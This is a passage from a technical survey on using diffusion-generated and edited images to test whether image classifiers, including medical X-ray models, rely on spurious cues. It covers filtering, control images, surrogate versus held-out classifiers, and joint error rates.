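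Several filters remove failures. One rejects a caption if the changed words are close in meaning to the class name, so that "dog" cannot become "cat" in a test of dogs. Another uses CLIP's numerical descriptions E of images and captions to check that the picture changed in the same way as the text:

agreement = cos( E(x′) − E(x), E(c′) − E(c) ),

where x and c are the original image and caption, and x′ and c′ the edited ones. (The published formula is 1 minus this cosine, and the published procedure keeps images with high values. Together these would keep the worst edits, so one of them is presumably a slip.) The edited image must also match the new caption better than the old one.

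Prabhu and colleagues tested four classifiers on the 15 classes of HardImageNet. For comparison, they included photographs passed through the generator with their captions unchanged, and photographs edited after one word of the caption was changed at random.

| Accuracy, per cent | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Regenerated, caption unchanged | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
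| Random word changed | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE edits | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

Passing a photograph through the generator barely affected accuracy (second row), so that step alone does not explain the 4 to 8 point falls with the LANCE edits. With 781 edited images, the margins of error are about 4 to 5 points, so the falls are probably real but their sizes are imprecise.

Wrong labels could explain a large part of the 5.8 points of accuracy that the ResNet-50 lost. Fifteen people looked at 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95 per cent. If the label no longer fits the other 5 per cent, and the ResNet-50 would have classified four-fifths of those images correctly before the edit, they could account for 4 of the 5.8 points. One such edit changed a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". Nobody rated the original photographs,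 so some of the doubtful labels may have been doubtful before the edit.

Individual pairs can be more informative than the average. When LANCE replaced the huskies in front of a dog sled with schnauzers, the ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled. The dogs' breed is not part of the sled, and a person can check whether the sled is still there by comparing the two pictures.

Changing the background affected the classifiers' confidence the most. However, to make a large change, LANCE has to reuse the original attention maps for fewer steps, which preserves less of the photograph. Raters also judged background edits the least successful, because some altered the wrong region. Edits to people had side effects too. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" altered the person's apparent gender and build, and changing "people" to "athletes" altered their apparent race. Prabhu and colleagues removed eight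 further images after checking the whole set for such problems.

### Keeping the treatment while removing the disease

In medical images, an edit can unintentionally change the cue under test. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (air around a lung, which makes it collapse) by inserting a chest drain, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. To test for this, one could remove the pneumothorax from an X-ray and leave the drain. But the generator has learned the same association, and Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) found in *RadEdit* that LANCE's method could remove such devices along with the disease, and that it also moved the borders of the lungs.

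The remedy uses two masks. The prompt affects only the area inside an "edit" mask, and after every step the program restores the original content inside a "keep" mask. The rest of the image can change slightly, without guidance from the prompt, which prevents sharp edges. A classifier still labeled the image as showing a pneumothorax after the pneumothorax was edited out and the drain was kept. The keep mask protects the drain, but the method assumes that disease and device mostly occupy different places, and someone has to supply the masks.

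Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, check afterwards whether an edit changed the cue. They train a generator to alter an X-ray until the classifier under test changes its diagnosis, and a separate detector d estimates whether the cue is present before and after:

score = | d(x) − d(x′) |.

A score near 1 means the edit added or removed the cue, which suggests that the classifier relies on it. In one dataset, the researchers had added a black dot to most of the X-rays with pneumonia. In another, medical devices accompanied most cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

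| | Dot, ordinary training | Dot, group-aware training | Devices, ordinary training | Devices, group-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue score | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Structural similarity to original (maximum 100) | 98.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

Group-aware training considers the images that break the usual pairing of cue and disease separately, so that a classifier cannot ignore them. Structural similarity, a standard check that an edit has preserved the patient's anatomy, hardly differs between the columns because removing a small dot or a wire changes few pixels. An edit can therefore preserve the anatomy almost perfectly and still change the wrong attribute.

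The score measures only the cue. To assess the disease, Kumar and colleagues inspected maps of where the images had changed, but they had no independent record of where the disease was. Their detector identified the dots perfectly but reached an AUC of only 0.82 for devices. If they trained it on the same X-rays, in which devices and effusion usually occur together, it may respond partly to the effusion.

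### Checking anatomy and identity in X-ray edits

The newest of these generators, RadCF, needs no masks. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) give it an X-ray with the patient's recorded sex, age and effusion status, and the view (whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front). They run the generator in reverse to obtain noise that should represent everything else about the patient, then change one attribute and run it forwards to generate the altered X-ray.

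Three tests measure whether an edit leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The composition test generates an image with no attribute changed and compares it with the original. The reversibility test changes an attribute, changes it back and compares the result with the original. Both can miss a side effect. The composition test involves no edit, and the reversibility test would show no fault if a change of view removed an effusion and the reverse change restored it. The third test uses separate classifiers to check every recorded attribute after the edit, so it can catch such an error.

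| Attribute changed | View as intended, per cent | Sex as intended, per cent | Effusion as intended, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | 99.6 | 94.8 | 72.6 |
| Sex | 99.7 | 96.4 | 80.7 |
| Age | 98.6 | 90.8 | 82.7 |
| Effusion | 99.7 | 96.8 | 65.9 |

"As intended" means that the changed attribute has its new value and the others keep their original values. Effusion matches the intended value least often. Some of the apparent failures must be errors by the checking classifiers, whose AUC for effusion was between 0.81 and 0.86. But the share of images with the intended effusion value is 8 to 10 points lower after a change of view than after a change of sex or age, so changing the view probably does alter some effusions. The share of effusion edits judged successful also depends on the classifier. It ranged from 32 to 47 per cent when Xing and colleagues checked identical images with six other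 classifiers, although the ranking of competing generators stayed nearly the same.

They then used view changes to test classifiers with a known fault. They trained effusion classifiers on ten sets of X-rays, each with a stronger correlation between view and effusion than the last. Changing the view altered 11 per cent of predictions at the weakest correlation and 47 per cent at the strongest, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Mirroring, shifting or recolouring the original X-rays did not produce a similar rise. A separate experiment at the same two levels gave 7 and 59 per cent, so the individual rates are imprecise, but the increase is large in both experiments.

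That increase is better evidence than any single rate. Even at the weakest level, effusion was nearly twice as common in one view as in the other (18 against 10 per cent), so the 11 per cent may include some real reliance on view. It may also include correct responses to effusions that the edit altered. Regenerating each X-ray with its view unchanged would have been a closer control than mirroring, because the regenerated images would also contain any traces left by the generator.

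Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption, that no unrecorded factor influences both the attributes and the image, cannot be tested on such data. They did test whether the noise, which should capture only what the recorded attributes leave out about the patient, also contains information about those attributes. For one version of the generator it did, since a simple classifier could recover the original view from the noise with an AUC of 0.97.

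Radiologists can find unintended changes in an edited image even when no classifier exists to detect them. For *RoentMod* (2025), Cooke, Jung and colleagues had two readers examine 800 X-rays to which a generator had added a disease. The readers judged 93 per cent realistic, but they had no real X-rays for comparison. For most diseases, they also found an enlarged heart that nobody had requested in 35 to 50 per cent of the edits, so a classifier that reports an enlarged heart after such an edit may be correct.

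Cooke and colleagues also compared the edited X-rays with real follow-up scans of patients who had developed the disease within two years. The follow-up scans are a realistic standard because two real scans of one patient also differ. When similarity was measured with CLIP, the edited X-rays were closer to the originals than the follow-up scans were, but they were farther away when it was measured with two other networks.

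## Images generated to exploit a particular classifier

In most of the designs so far, a person or a language model chose what to change in the picture, and the classifier only labelled the result. A tester can also use the classifier's output to guide the changes. A program generates an image, calculates which small changes to the generator's inputs would push the classifier further towards an error, makes those changes and generates the image again. DASH used this method to adjust a picture until a model reported an object that wasn't in it, and the X-ray generator of Kumar and colleagues also used it. An earlier system, DiG-IN, is the clearest example of what such a search can find.

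### The image as a function of its inputs

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, used Stable Diffusion with the deterministic sampler DDIM, so the finished image x depends only on the starting noise and the text conditioning:

x = G(z_T, C₁ … C_T, ∅₁ … ∅_T).

Here z_T is the starting noise, Cₜ is the encoded prompt at step t, and ∅ₜ is the encoded empty prompt, which the generator uses for its unprompted prediction. Normally C and ∅ are the same at every step. Augustin and colleagues let them vary between steps, which gives the search more values to adjust.

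The search then goes as follows:

1. Encode the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name, and draw random starting noise.
2. Run the 25 denoising steps, decode the image and calculate a score from the classifier's output.
3. Trace the gradient of that score back through the classifier, the decoder and all 25 steps.
4. Adjust the noise and the conditioning slightly to raise the score, and repeat.

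Augustin and colleagues ran 15 rounds per image when they compared classifiers. The weights of the generator and the classifier stay fixed, so the method needs no training and works with any classifier whose gradients the tester can calculate. The method can't test commercial systems that return only a label.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

To find errors peculiar to one classifier, f, Augustin and colleagues compared it with a second one, g, and maximised the difference between their confidence in a class y:

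p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x).

Maximising the first term alone would often produce a typical example of the class, which f correctly recognises. The second term discourages this, because g would recognise a typical example too. As an invented example, suppose a picture of a waffle iron gets 0.95 from f and 0.93 from g, a difference of 0.02, while a plate of waffles gets 0.90 and 0.05, a difference of 0.85. The search will move from the iron towards the waffles, even though nobody specified waffles as a possible cue.

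Handwritten prompts and fixed templates can test only the attributes that someone thought to include. A gradient-based search does not need a list of attributes, and the conditioning it finds need not correspond to any words, so it can reach images that would be hard to describe.

In the main experiment, f was a CLIP model used as a "zero-shot" classifier, meaning that it had not been trained on ImageNet's labels and chose the class whose name best matched the picture. The second classifier was a ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet. Augustin and colleagues then searched LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, for similar real images, using text queries such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table".

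| CLIP's label | What the generated image showed | Real images found in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge | Many with the same error |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table | Many with the same error |
| Waffle iron | A waffle | Same error, but ConvNeXt-B was also confident about some waffles |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" against outer space | Only a few that fit the pattern |

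CLIP also made these errors on real images, so it wasn't reacting only to some flaw in the generated ones. The real images don't show how common the errors are, because a search tool picked those images to match a description of the failure. Replacing ConvNeXt-B with a ViT-B led to much the same errors, which suggests that they come from CLIP and not from a peculiarity of ConvNeXt-B.

Only some of the four are spurious cues in the strict sense. Waffles appear with waffle irons, but stone does not appear with steel bridges. Augustin and colleagues attribute the errors to how CLIP's text encoder combines the words of a class name.

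The waffles also show a weakness of the objective. The search tends to miss cues that classifiers share. If both classifiers label an empty feeder "hummingbird" with 0.9 confidence, the difference is zero, and the search will move away from the feeder.

A large difference also doesn't show which classifier is wrong. When Augustin and colleagues compared an adversarially robust classifier with a standard one, the objects became smooth and cartoon-like but kept their shapes, and the standard classifier no longer recognised them. When ConvNeXt-B was compared with ViT-B, the search produced images of empty wine glasses, which ConvNeXt-B wrongly labelled "goblet" and ViT-B wrongly labelled "red wine".

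### Adding a cue to a picture of something else

The same method can test a suspected cue directly. Augustin and colleagues took components from the search behind Spurious ImageNet and increased a component's contribution αₗ to the class score, starting from a picture of a different class. In simplified form, they maximised

αₗ(x) − w · ‖ M ⊙ (x − x₀) ‖²,

where x₀ is the original picture and the mask M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The second term penalises changes to the object, so most of the change has to happen in the background.

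For "great white shark", the component responds to water and foam. Increasing the component in one picture of a fireboat and another of an alligator changed the water's surface, and the classifier then predicted "great white shark" for both. The boat and the alligator were still visible, and nothing in either picture looked like a shark.

In one respect, this is stronger evidence than a photograph of an empty feeder, for which ImageNet has no correct label. Here a correct label was available, but the altered water was enough to make the classifier choose a wrong one.

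Augustin and colleagues also varied single features of a network. Increasing one feature linked to "fiddler crab" added sand around the crab, and decreasing it removed the sand. The crab itself hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically. An older technique that alters the pixels directly raised such features even further, but produced mostly artificial patterns and usually lowered confidence in the class. An image that raises a feature more is therefore not necessarily more informative.

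### Why a successful search gives no error rate

A search of this kind can prove that a failure exists, since one image is enough. It does not measure how often the classifier fails, because it does not sample at random from the images the classifier will receive. It may find a failure in 15 rounds whether such images make up one in a hundred of those the classifier will receive or one in a hundred million.

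Some papers report how often a search succeeds, which is easy to mistake for the classifier's error rate. *SD-NAE* describes a search that alters only the numbers representing the class word, such as "broccoli", to make a ResNet-50 mislabel the generated image. It succeeded in 43.5 per cent of 200 attempts. The classifier made no errors on the starting images, because the researchers had kept only those it labelled correctly. They had also started with 100 classes, dropped those on which its accuracy was below 90 per cent, and picked ten of the remaining 25 by hand.

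An attempt counted as a success if any image produced during the search fooled the classifier while still showing the right object. The success rate was 20 per cent when the researchers altered the encoded prompt as a whole and 10 per cent when they altered the starting noise. Because the classifier was the same each time, these percentages depend on the search method at least as much as on the classifier. They are therefore a poor basis for ranking classifiers, since one whose gradients are harder to follow may be fooled less often without being more reliable.

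A search that finds no classifier failure also proves little. The search may stop at a poor solution, or the classifier may fail on something that the generator cannot draw, as Augustin and colleagues acknowledge.

To estimate how often a failure found by the search occurs, a tester has to look for it in images collected for another purpose. Augustin and colleagues did this for stone arch bridges, which belong to ImageNet's class "viaduct". CLIP labelled 14 per cent of the validation photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge". ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so this is seven photographs, and the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

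They then generated altered versions of the misclassified photographs that CLIP labelled "viaduct". The shape of the arch changed, which suggests that CLIP separates the two classes by shape instead of material.

### Meaningful changes and adversarial patterns

Carefully calculated pixel changes that are invisible to people can change a classifier's prediction. Programs find these adversarial changes by following the classifier's gradient, which DiG-IN also follows. If its search had ended in such changes, the classifier might have labeled the fireboat a "great white shark" for reasons unrelated to water.

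The diffusion model makes this less likely. The search can alter only the generator's inputs, and the denoising steps tend to remove patterns that natural images lack. Other researchers even use diffusion models to clean adversarial patterns out of images. As a further safeguard, Augustin and colleagues calculated the score s on 16 random crops of the picture, each with a little added noise, and followed the average:

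score = (1/16) · Σᵢ s( cropᵢ(x) + noiseᵢ ).

A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect in most of the crops, but foam on the water keeps its effect in every crop that shows it. In one test with a picture of a house finch, averaging the gradient over crops concentrated it on the bird, whereas without averaging it was scattered over the whole image.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that an image can look natural and still reveal little about the classifier. A classifier's output can have small, meaningless irregularities even among natural images. Suppose its confidence in "shark" rises gradually, with small bumps, as the water gets foamier. A search for the smallest change that alters the label may stop at the first bump that crosses the threshold, and the resulting image will show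 little about how foam affects the classifier.

Their method, SCE, therefore trains a copy of the classifier whose output varies more smoothly. The search follows the copy's gradient but stops only when the original classifier's prediction changes.

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) measured how much this matters by counting an edit as successful only if it changed the answers of both the original classifier and a second network trained from scratch to imitate it. A pattern that exploits the exact weights of the original should not change the second network's answer.

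Bender and Morik's two tasks were to judge the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the cue, and to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, with gender as the cue. In both, the cue matched the class in 98 per cent of the training images. DiME, ACE and FastDiME are earlier methods that combine a classifier's gradient with a diffusion model, and DiDAE is their own method.

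| Method | Successful edits, squares (per cent) | Successful edits, blond hair (per cent) | Images per second, blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0 | 20.0 | 0.01 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 26.5 | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 6.5 | 12.0 | 1.25 |
| SCE | 36.0 | 92.0 | 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 17.5 | 42.0 | 12.04 |

The low figures for the first three methods do not distinguish edits that fool only the original classifier from edits that fail to change its prediction at all. The comparison may also favour SCE, which searches for edits using one imitation of the classifier and is then tested on another.

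Every method therefore still needs some checks. Someone has to compare the picture before and after the search and name what changed, because a change that nobody can name is not evidence of a cue. The tester should then produce that change without the search, using a plain prompt or real photographs, as Augustin and colleagues did with LAION. Classifiers that were not used in the search can provide a further check.

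### Faster searches and readable results

DiDAE owes its speed to doing without the gradient search. It describes a picture by a list of numbers z from an existing model such as CLIP, changes z in one calculation and has a diffusion model draw the result. To choose the change, Bender and Morik approximate the classifier by a linear rule, w · z, whose sign gives the label. For an attribute with direction v, the new description is

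z′ = z − 2 · (w · z) / (w · v) · v.

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives w · z′ = −w · z, so the label flips. If w · z is 3 and w · v is 1, the step is 6 units long. If the attribute hardly matters to the classifier and w · v is only 0.1, the step is 60 units long, which may lead far outside the range of images the diffusion model can draw. Bender and Morik suspect that this caused some of their failures.

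Even so, on the faces DiDAE produced about five successful edits per second, while SCE took almost a minute for each one. But DiDAE can find only cues that z represents, and the linear rule may miss some of what the classifier does.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead. A language model fills the blanks in a fixed sentence, Stable Diffusion generates a picture from that sentence, and the classifier's gradient influences which words the language model picks. The search takes about ten minutes per class. Because it produces a readable prompt, anyone can generate new pictures from that prompt with fresh noise and count the errors. The count gives an error rate, though only for pictures from that prompt.

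For 15 ImageNet classes with known spurious features, 63 per cent of the images generated from DEXTER's prompts activated the target class, against 43 per cent of those generated from the class name alone. This 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 25 points, if one treats the two sets as independent, because the results varied widely between classes. For 15 classes whose features belong to the object, the two kinds of prompt did about equally well (88 and 86 per cent). Because DEXTER searches only words, it can also miss a cue that has no convenient word, the kind of cue that DiG-IN can find.

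*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow-matching model to turn an image of one class directly into an image of another. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide, the classifier assigned every altered image to the intended class. FastDiME achieved this for only 16 per cent of its images and used about 900 times as much computation. But if the model turns a frog into a convincing ship, "ship" is the correct answer. The change of label would be evidence of a spurious cue only if the object had stayed the same.

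The location of the change can help tell the two cases apart. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to confine each edit to one region. If that region lies outside the object, the classifier is probably relying on a spurious cue.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) treats classifier-guided edits as defective because they reflect the classifier's shortcuts. Its method learns what distinguishes two sets of medical images, such as those of patients and healthy people, without using a classifier. This suits a doctor who wants to see what a disease looks like, but someone testing a classifier needs the edits to expose its shortcuts.

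### Repairing the classifier with its own counterexamples

If the generated images contain the cue, training the classifier on them with correct labels should make it rely on the cue less. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses SCE to alter each training image until the classifier changes its prediction. A "teacher" then judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If that feature has not changed, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label and retrains the classifier.

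They measured accuracy separately for images with and without the cue in each of two classes, and averaged the four results.

| Task (and cue) | Before, per cent | After, per cent | Best other method, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 94.5 | 78.6 |
| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 79.1 | 77.5 |
| Cancer in tissue samples (hospital) | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
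| Stage of ovarian follicles (size) | 65.9 | 83.9 | 79.8 |

The quality of the search made a large difference. With ACE instead of SCE, the repair worked almost as well for smiling (79.4 per cent) but had no effect on the squares or the tissue samples. When the teacher accepted and rejected images at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so more training images alone do not explain the improvement.

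The rat ovarian follicles show that the method can expose a cue that is not a separate object. A follicle's stage depends on its layers of cells, but follicles at the later stage are usually larger. The altered images differed from the originals in follicle size before the repair and in the cells afterwards.

In most of these experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such data could train the classifier on it directly. Bender and colleagues also tested a human teacher, who improved the classifier, but only on the squares and with a weaker correlation.

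## Checking whether several classifiers rely on the same cue

When a cue misleads one classifier, the cause may be an accident of that network's training. If the same images mislead several networks that different people trained in different ways, the cause is more likely something the networks share, such as the training photographs, and retraining one of them will not remove it. Testers therefore often run their images through several classifiers. But classifiers can agree without relying on the cue, and the figures researchers usually publish do not show how often the classifiers agreed.

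### What agreement can mean

Suppose four classifiers all assign the label "hummingbird" to a picture generated to show a feeder with no birds. They may all have learned from ImageNet to associate feeders with hummingbirds, which is what the tester wants to establish. But the generator may have left a trace, such as an unnatural texture, that affects all four in the same way. Or the picture may contain a small hummingbird that the tester overlooked, in which case the label is correct.

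Adding more classifiers makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one network, but it does not rule out the trace or an overlooked bird. Keeping only the pictures on which all the classifiers agree even raises the share that contain an overlooked bird. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 generated feeder pictures contain a bird. All four classifiers answer "hummingbird" for 90 of those 100 pictures and for 198 (2 per cent) of the other 9,900. Of the 288 pictures kept, 31 per cent contain a bird, compared with 1 per cent before filtering.

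A sound check therefore needs more than a list of error rates:

1. Record the label that each classifier gives to each image.
2. Report the joint rate, which is the share of images that mislead every classifier in the group.
3. Include classifiers with different architectures and different training data. If feeders mislead only the networks trained on ImageNet, the association probably comes from ImageNet.
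4. Keep some classifiers out of the selection. A surrogate classifier helps to select or filter the images, and a target classifier is tested on them without having had any part in selecting them.
5. Run every classifier on control images from the same generator that lack the cue, and have people look for the class object in both sets.

Control images cannot reveal a trace that the generator leaves only when it draws feeders, so a second generator is a useful check. Wiles and colleagues repeated their test of flies on flowers with 30 images of each kind from OpenAI's DALL·E 2. The ResNet-50 labelled nine of the flies on flowers "bee" and none of the plain flies. With Stable Diffusion, it labelled two of the flies on flowers "bee" and one of the plain flies, a difference too small to be evidence either way.

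### Why separate rates are not enough

Let pᵢ be the share of images that mislead classifier i, for m classifiers. The joint rate J must satisfy

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ).

The upper limit holds because an image that misleads every classifier also misleads the one with the lowest rate. The lower limit holds because a share 1 − pᵢ of the images does not mislead classifier i, and in the worst case these are different images for each classifier, so the shares add up. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same limits for one model's correct answers on clean and altered copies of the same images.

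MaungMaung and colleagues describe their generated images as "consistently spurious across different classifiers", but they published only the percentage that misled each classifier, not the percentage that misled all four. For hummingbird, the rates were 90.67, 60, 100 and 98 per cent. Subtracting 300 from their sum gives the minimum that misled all four, 48.67 per cent, and the lowest rate gives the maximum, 60 per cent. At least 40 per cent of the images therefore failed to mislead one or more of the classifiers. For koala, the rates were 52, 56, 66.67 and 78.67 per cent. These sum to less than 300, so anywhere from none to 52 per cent of the 75 koala images could have misled all four.

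The joint rate for the photographs is at least 6 out of 75, or 8 per cent, because the researchers had picked six reference photographs per class that misled all four classifiers.

| Class | Joint rate for photographs, per cent | Joint rate for generated images, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | 8 to 33 | 49 to 60 |
| Freight car | 44 to 73 | 91 to 95 |
| Fireboat | 8 to 45 | 29 to 80 |
| Gondola | 8 to 49 | 100 |
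| Flagpole | 89 to 95 | 96 to 99 |
| Koala | 8 to 39 | 0 to 52 |

In four classes the ranges do not overlap, so the generated images misled all four classifiers at once more often than the photographs did, though for flagpole the difference may be a single image. The published rates are not enough to tell whether the same is true for fireboat and koala, but the labels for each image would be.

Even a high joint rate for these four classifiers is weak evidence about classifiers in general. Three of the four are versions of ResNet-50. The study used all four to choose the reference photographs, and it also took the features for the additional loss from the robust ResNet-50. It has no target classifier, so it cannot show whether the images would mislead a fifth network.

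One of its smaller experiments suggests that the agreement may be fragile. MaungMaung and colleagues used their fine-tuned generator to place the flower on a beach, on Mount Fuji, in a garden and in a market. Images in which the new setting was clearly visible misled at most one classifier. The images that misled all of them had blurred backgrounds, so the classifiers may have been reacting partly to the close-up style of the reference photographs.

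But a low joint rate does not show that the classifiers have learned different cues. Wiles and colleagues also tested two vision transformers on flies.

| Classifier | Plain flies labelled "bee", per cent | Flies on a flower labelled "bee", per cent | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0014 | 0.72 | 497-fold |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0002 | 0.023 | 114-fold |
| ViT-B/8 | 0.0002 | 0.0027 | 13.5-fold |

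The flower makes the confusion more common in all three networks, so they seem to share the association. But the joint rate cannot exceed 0.0027 per cent, and at most about one in 270 of the images that mislead the ResNet-50 would also mislead ViT-B/8. A tester should therefore report both the joint rate and the increase in each classifier's confusion rate over its own control images.

### Selecting with some classifiers and testing on others

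Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, used surrogates to build a test set of objects in unusual contexts. Here the object is present, and a classifier fails if it gives any other label. They proceeded as follows:

1. Combine 113 object categories with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials in prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field", and generate the images with Stable Diffusion.
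2. Keep an image only if four surrogates all misclassify it. Three of these were CLIP models and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50.
3. Have people remove images in which the object is not recognisable or usable as the named category, or which show more than one category.

The last step involved 679 online workers, who agreed 91 per cent of the time. The final set has 4,835 images, 3,764 of which vary the background.

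Before the filtering, the unusual contexts caused few errors. CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the surrogates, recognised 94 to 96 per cent of the generated objects, compared with 75 per cent in ImageNet photographs. After the filtering, ViT-B/16, a smaller CLIP model that had not been a surrogate, scored 21.9 per cent, compared with 68 per cent on ImageNet.

The strange backgrounds may not explain this fall. Zhang and colleagues also used the surrogates to filter ordinary ImageNet photographs, and tested the same targets on those that remained.

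| Accuracy, per cent | ImageNet | ImageNet, filtered | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

Filtering the photographs lowered accuracy even further, although they involved no generator or chosen context, so most of the fall on ImageNet-D reflects the selection. Wrong labels may explain part of the very low score on the filtered photographs. A mislabelled picture will usually count as an error for every surrogate, and people had removed such pictures from ImageNet-D.

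The experiment shows that models share errors. If the target's errors were unrelated to the surrogates' errors, filtering would have left its accuracy near 68 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of surrogates from one to eight, the targets' accuracy fell, although more slowly beyond four. But shared errors could come from small or half-hidden objects as well as from misleading backgrounds. To isolate the background, Zhang and colleagues would have needed each target's accuracy on unfiltered images with and without it. They report unfiltered accuracy only for CLIP ViT-L/14.

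The results for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about images, are not directly comparable with CLIP's. Zhang and colleagues gave these two models a choice between the correct category and the wrong category to which CLIP ViT-L/14 assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so LLaVA's 49.65 per cent is no better than chance, whereas CLIP's 21.9 per cent is far above chance because its task had many categories.

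This choice matters because LLaVA uses the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, the part that turns a picture into numbers, and LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder of a higher-resolution version. Both CLIP models were surrogates, so neither LLaVA model is a fully independent target. MiniGPT-4 has a different encoder but scored 72 per cent, the same as LLaVA-1.5, so sharing an encoder does not by itself determine the result.

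*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) compares six surrogates for selecting images, including convolutional networks, transformers, self-supervised models and CLIP models. Accuracy fell whichever surrogate was used.

Wiles and colleagues measured how many errors carry over when a single network selects the images. They took captions from the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, a collection of pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong, and generated up to a thousand images from each caption. From these they kept one set of 12,332 images that a ResNet-50 misclassified and another of 9,536 that a ViT-B/16 misclassified. An image again counted as misclassified if the right label was not among the network's top three.

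| Selected with | Share that a retrained copy also misclassified, per cent | Share that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k also misclassified, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78 | 39 to 53 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77 | 50 to 61 |

The retrained copies differed from the originals only in the random numbers used in training, but they classified more than a fifth of the images correctly, so the originals' errors were partly due to chance. The pretrained networks made fewer of these errors, perhaps because they had seen more kinds of object. But many of them also had a different architecture, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

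These transfer rates also lack a baseline. The captions came from difficult photographs, so the other networks might also have misclassified many unselected images generated from the same captions. The generator also sometimes drew the wrong object, and every competent classifier would appear to fail on those images.

### A design with held-out classifiers and held-out images

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) deals with several of these problems, using cut-out photographs instead of generated images. Li pasted eight kinds of object, such as cars and aeroplanes, onto eight kinds of background. A pairing gives each kind of object a different background, so there are 40,320 possible pairings.

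Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves of similar accuracy and used one half to find the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds, the one on which that half's average accuracy was lowest. Li then tested the other half on that pairing and on 200 random ones. All pairings contain the same objects and the same backgrounds in equal numbers, and only the combinations differ. A background that is merely distracting therefore affects accuracy on both the hardest pairing and the random ones.

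Pasting can itself cause errors, as a generator can. As a control, Li pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded any held-out classifier whose number of correct answers, out of 800, changed by more than eight. Of the 20 classifiers, 18 passed on the original photographs and 14 passed on a new set.

The held-out classifiers scored 7.4 percentage points lower on the hardest pairing than on the random ones when tested with the photographs used to choose that pairing. Li does not consider this sufficient evidence, because the hardest of so many pairings will partly reflect peculiarities of those photographs. With 1,600 new photographs, accuracy was still 6.6 points lower, at 43.7 per cent compared with 50.3 per cent for the random pairings. This is the better estimate, because neither the classifiers nor the photographs had influenced the choice of pairing.

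Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, account for most of the fall in accuracy. In the half used to choose the pairing, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 points lower on buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower on clouds. When Li removed aeroplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea, the fall on the remaining objects and backgrounds was too uncertain to count as transfer.

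The study reports average accuracy, so it does not show how many images misled all the classifiers. Every classifier was trained to recognise ImageNet's classes, so the result also does not show whether the associations come from ImageNet or would arise from almost any collection of photographs.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two classifiers with high error rates will often be wrong on the same images by luck. A standard correction, called error consistency, is

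κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Here p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If r₁ and r₂ are the two error rates, then

p_exp = r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

A value of 1 means that the two classifiers get exactly the same images wrong, and 0 means that they agree no more than expected by chance. For cue-only images, a classifier counts as wrong if it predicts the cue's class.

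Suppose two classifiers each label 80 of 100 feeder pictures "hummingbird". They would agree on 68 per cent by chance. If 66 pictures mislead both and six mislead neither, they agree on 72 per cent, and κ is (0.72 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.125. If 78 mislead both and 18 mislead neither, they agree on 96 per cent, and κ is 0.875.

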